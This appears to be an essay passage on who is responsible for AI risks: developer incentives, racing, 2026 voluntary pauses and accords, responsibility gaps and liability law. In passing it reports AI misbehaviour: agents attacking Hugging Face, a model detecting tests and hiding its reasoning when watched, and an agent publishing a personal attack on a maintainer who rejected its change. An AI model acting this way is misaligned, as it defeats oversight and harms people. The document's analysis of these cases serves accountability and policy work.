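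The experts agreed more about who should act. On a scale from 1 to 5, they typically gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and they scored governments, regulators and standards bodies about the same. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible. "Responsibility" here combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal part in the harm, so the scores don't show whether the experts blamed developers or just thought they were in the best position to help. The difference matters for a race, because a developer may have a duty to help end it without being able to do so alone.

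### Matching measures to causes

If the danger comes from a single system, the natural remedies are to train it better, test it before release and contain it during testing. Developers also need to learn from failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal from METR, which had already documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff, and retrain models without parts of their training data to see which parts caused the behaviour. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much less access.

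Testing becomes less reliable when a model can recognise a test. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

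Alignment doesn't prevent misuse. Developers can guard against outside attackers by filtering requests, checking who their customers are, banning accounts and protecting their models from theft. But a request filter wouldn't stop a chief executive who can switch it off, so plots by insiders call for different checks, such as requiring several people to approve changes to a model's training, protecting whistleblowers, and letting outsiders audit the training process for secret loyalties.

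Diffuse risks call for rules that bind everyone or for changes to people's incentives. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the Delphi study, mentions competition policy and labour protections, because safeguards on models may not stop a race or replace the influence workers lose.

Suppose a two-month delay for extra testing would cost a company $1 billion in sales and reduce the expected harm to society by $4 billion, but only $0.1 billion of that harm would fall on the company. The company would lose money by waiting. If courts made it pay for half the harm it caused, the delay would save it about $2 billion, more than the sales it would lose.

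Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company worth $200 billion that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage creates $20 billion in expected harm. But it can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though insurers might also be unable to pay for a disaster of that size.

### Why one careful company isn't enough

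A measure aimed at one actor can work perfectly and still leave a diffuse risk almost unchanged. Suppose the leading AI company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps going at the same speed. A six-week pause by the leader would delay the most advanced AI by six weeks, but a year-long pause would delay it by only three months, because the rival would catch up after three months and take the lead.

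The same limit applies to countries. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a law that stopped every American company would delay the most advanced AI by a year at most, unless China also slowed down or the United States slowed China some other way, such as by limiting its access to chips.

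One company's caution can still do some good, because it makes that company's own models less dangerous and rivals may copy it. In a second essay on the subject, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then often take an interest in the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks it has a serious drawback, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that pushes the others to go faster.

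### How many organisations should control powerful AI?

Some measures reduce one kind of risk but increase another. Limiting control of powerful AI to a few organisations, for example, means fewer possible attackers, fewer places to steal it from and fewer competitors racing to build it. But it makes it easier for one of those organisations, or a government that commands one, to seize power. If many organisations control powerful AI, they can resist each other, but any one of them might start a catastrophe.

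To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each organisation that controls a leading AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with it, whether through malice or carelessness. Each also has a 10 percent chance of trying to seize power, and each of the others has a 50 percent chance of stopping the attempt. All these chances are independent.

| Organisations in control | At least one causes a catastrophe | One seizes power | Either |
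|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.2% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | almost 0% | 63.4% |

Adding a second organisation barely reduces the danger of a coup, because the second can resist a coup but might also attempt one. With these numbers, the safest number of organisations is six. If each were ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe, it would be about ten. The table leaves out racing, which would usually make larger numbers less safe, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It also assumes that the organisations are independent, which they wouldn't be if they all obeyed the same president.

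People who favour keeping AI in fewer hands can point out that a catastrophe may be impossible to reverse, as may the release of a downloadable model, and that a small group is easier to inspect. Five companies can also negotiate an agreement more easily than five hundred.

The case for giving more people control of AI starts with the question of who would oversee the few who would otherwise control it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objected to Amodei's proposals because they depend on officials whom nobody has "aligned". He also expects that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow will protect those laboratories from competition, Freedom Bunker reports. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has given a similar warning, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Both men's concerns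 are reasonable, although Le Pogam runs the kind of company that might gain from looser rules. Another reason for wider access is that defenders need good AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

The Delphi experts rated weapons and cyberattacks about as dangerous as power centralisation, so their answers don't clearly favour either side.

Separating control of a model from use of it removes part of the conflict. One company can let a billion people use its model while keeping control of the only copy. Several independent companies could each hold a powerful model and offer it to the public with filters against dangerous requests. This would provide some protection against both attackers and coups. But the companies would still race each other, so the arrangement would need rules that apply to all of them.

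### Did anyone slow down in 2026?

Several companies said in 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, which makes the year a useful test of whether competitors can hold back together. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez calls the decision admirable and expensive. But since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

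In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took up a phrase from the title of a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group could take over much of the internet.

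Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Each step involves more actors than the last, and a company can take only the first on its own. Even discussing the second could be legally risky, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

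Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and OpenAI followed. By December, thezvi judged that neither was giving evaluators everything it had promised, partly because both companies wanted to protect trade secrets.

The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

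According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting with the government on 3 December to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. The board committees were to aim for a first meeting by the end of January as well.

All four promises concern what happens inside each company. A company that keeps them might catch a misaligned model, and an honest auditor might notice an insider's plot. None of the promises limits how fast the companies build new models or gives any company a reason to wait for the others, though the accord could ease competition slightly by making all six pay for similar checks.

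In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called for a law requiring a company that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. If each model helped to build its successor in four months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months, so four generations would take about 28 months instead of 16.

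Anthropic had meanwhile adopted its own wait, but only for 14 days and with an exception for safety research. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and held back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. One would expect a company in a race to choose 14 days for itself rather than 60 to 90, because it can accept a long wait only if its competitors have to wait too. Amodei describes the 14-day rule as an experiment, so there may be other reasons for its length.

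Outsiders cannot check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company decides for itself when it is ready to continue. Its author accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay to investors in October, in a statement that could have had legal consequences if false. But Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November.

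Companies sometimes made real sacrifices, at least for a few weeks, and two of them let evaluators in. But by early December, no agreement or law limited the pace for all of them. Supporters of voluntary action could reply that a few months is too short a trial. Still, each pause lasted only as long as the company that began it wanted, which makes voluntary pauses a weak safeguard against competition.

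### When there seems to be no one to blame

So far, the question has been who should prevent a future harm. After a disaster, people also want to know who should be held responsible for it, and the two questions can have different answers. In the market version of the blackout, nobody meant to cut off the city's power and perhaps nobody broke a rule, but the market operator could have kept larger reserves and can do so next time.

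In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores what the others did, while blaming everyone equally ignores how much more some of them did or knew. Thompson thought that individuals should still answer for their own contributions. In AI, the contributors may be the people who collected the data, trained the model, built a product on it and used it.

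The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in 2004, the "responsibility gap". We usually hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. This can happen even if only one person was involved, so reducing the number of contributors wouldn't solve it.

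Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that in some arrangements no amount of effort can make anyone answerable. They reviewed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals and listed 20 conditions that hinder accountability. They also divided the problem of many hands into four types. Responsibility can spread within an organisation, between organisations, or along chains of AI systems that create or train other systems, and it can disappear when a company is powerful enough to write the rules that apply to it.

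They tested the list on OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can use to run an AI agent. One such agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had accounts on several sites under a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could find out who was running it. OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

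Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. That count makes the case look worse than it is, because at least three of the conditions would be met by any AI system today, even one with a well-known and wealthy owner. For example, no current AI system is a legal person or can learn from punishment. They also chose a particularly autonomous system and relied on three public sources.

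Their claim that effort can't help is partly true by definition, because it applies only as long as the arrangement stays the same. They accept that new rules or incentives could change most of the conditions. For example, a rule that every agent must carry a traceable link to its operator would have removed much of the mystery in the matplotlib case. But no rule can make current AI systems experience punishment or remorse. For such cases, Nguyen and colleagues recommend making some human liable regardless of fault, or restricting where people may use the system.

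One interviewee compared AI to a dog: if it bites you, you sue the owner. Holding owners liable is a good answer to much of the responsibility gap, because a court can order them to pay for harm they didn't foresee without deciding that they were morally to blame.

An AI may have no owner to hold responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Similarly, a court could seize an AI's money or halt its software, and the law could give the AI this one part of legal personhood without giving it the vote.

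The comparison with ships is limited because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas an AI might have no money and many copies. Companies might also use AI "persons" to shield themselves from claims, as shipowners have used shell companies.

### Whom the law makes answerable

Existing law mostly avoids these puzzles by assigning responsibility to companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. It will also put duties on organisations that use AI in areas such as hiring. Nguyen and colleagues note that lawyers dispute how the act applies to open-source agents like OpenClaw.

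The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, leaving the companies to divide the cost. This rule helps with the problem of many hands, but only if a product was defective. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside a business.

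In the United States, much of the law comes from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition fits misuse and misalignment quite well, but it leaves out a race between companies and any slow loss of human influence, because neither is a single incident.

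Such laws also depend on companies describing their safety practices honestly. Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies may give regulators one document and follow another.

A second Californian law, AB 316, deals with the responsibility gap directly. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

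Lawmakers disagree about whether companies should pay for harm when they have done nothing wrong. Amodei thinks AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, that courts should divide responsibility by fault, and that obeying safety laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Under this rule, if a grid company and its supplier ran every known test and their AI agent still cut off a city's power, the residents would probably get nothing. Liability without fault would compensate them. It would also give companies a reason to consider both whether to use the agent at all and how carefully to test it. Opponents worry that it would discourage useful products whose makers can't foresee every failure.

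Baker Botts reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how far existing liability law covers them. Both are looking for wrongdoing by particular companies, so they are better suited to the Hugging Face attack than to a race in which every company obeys the law.
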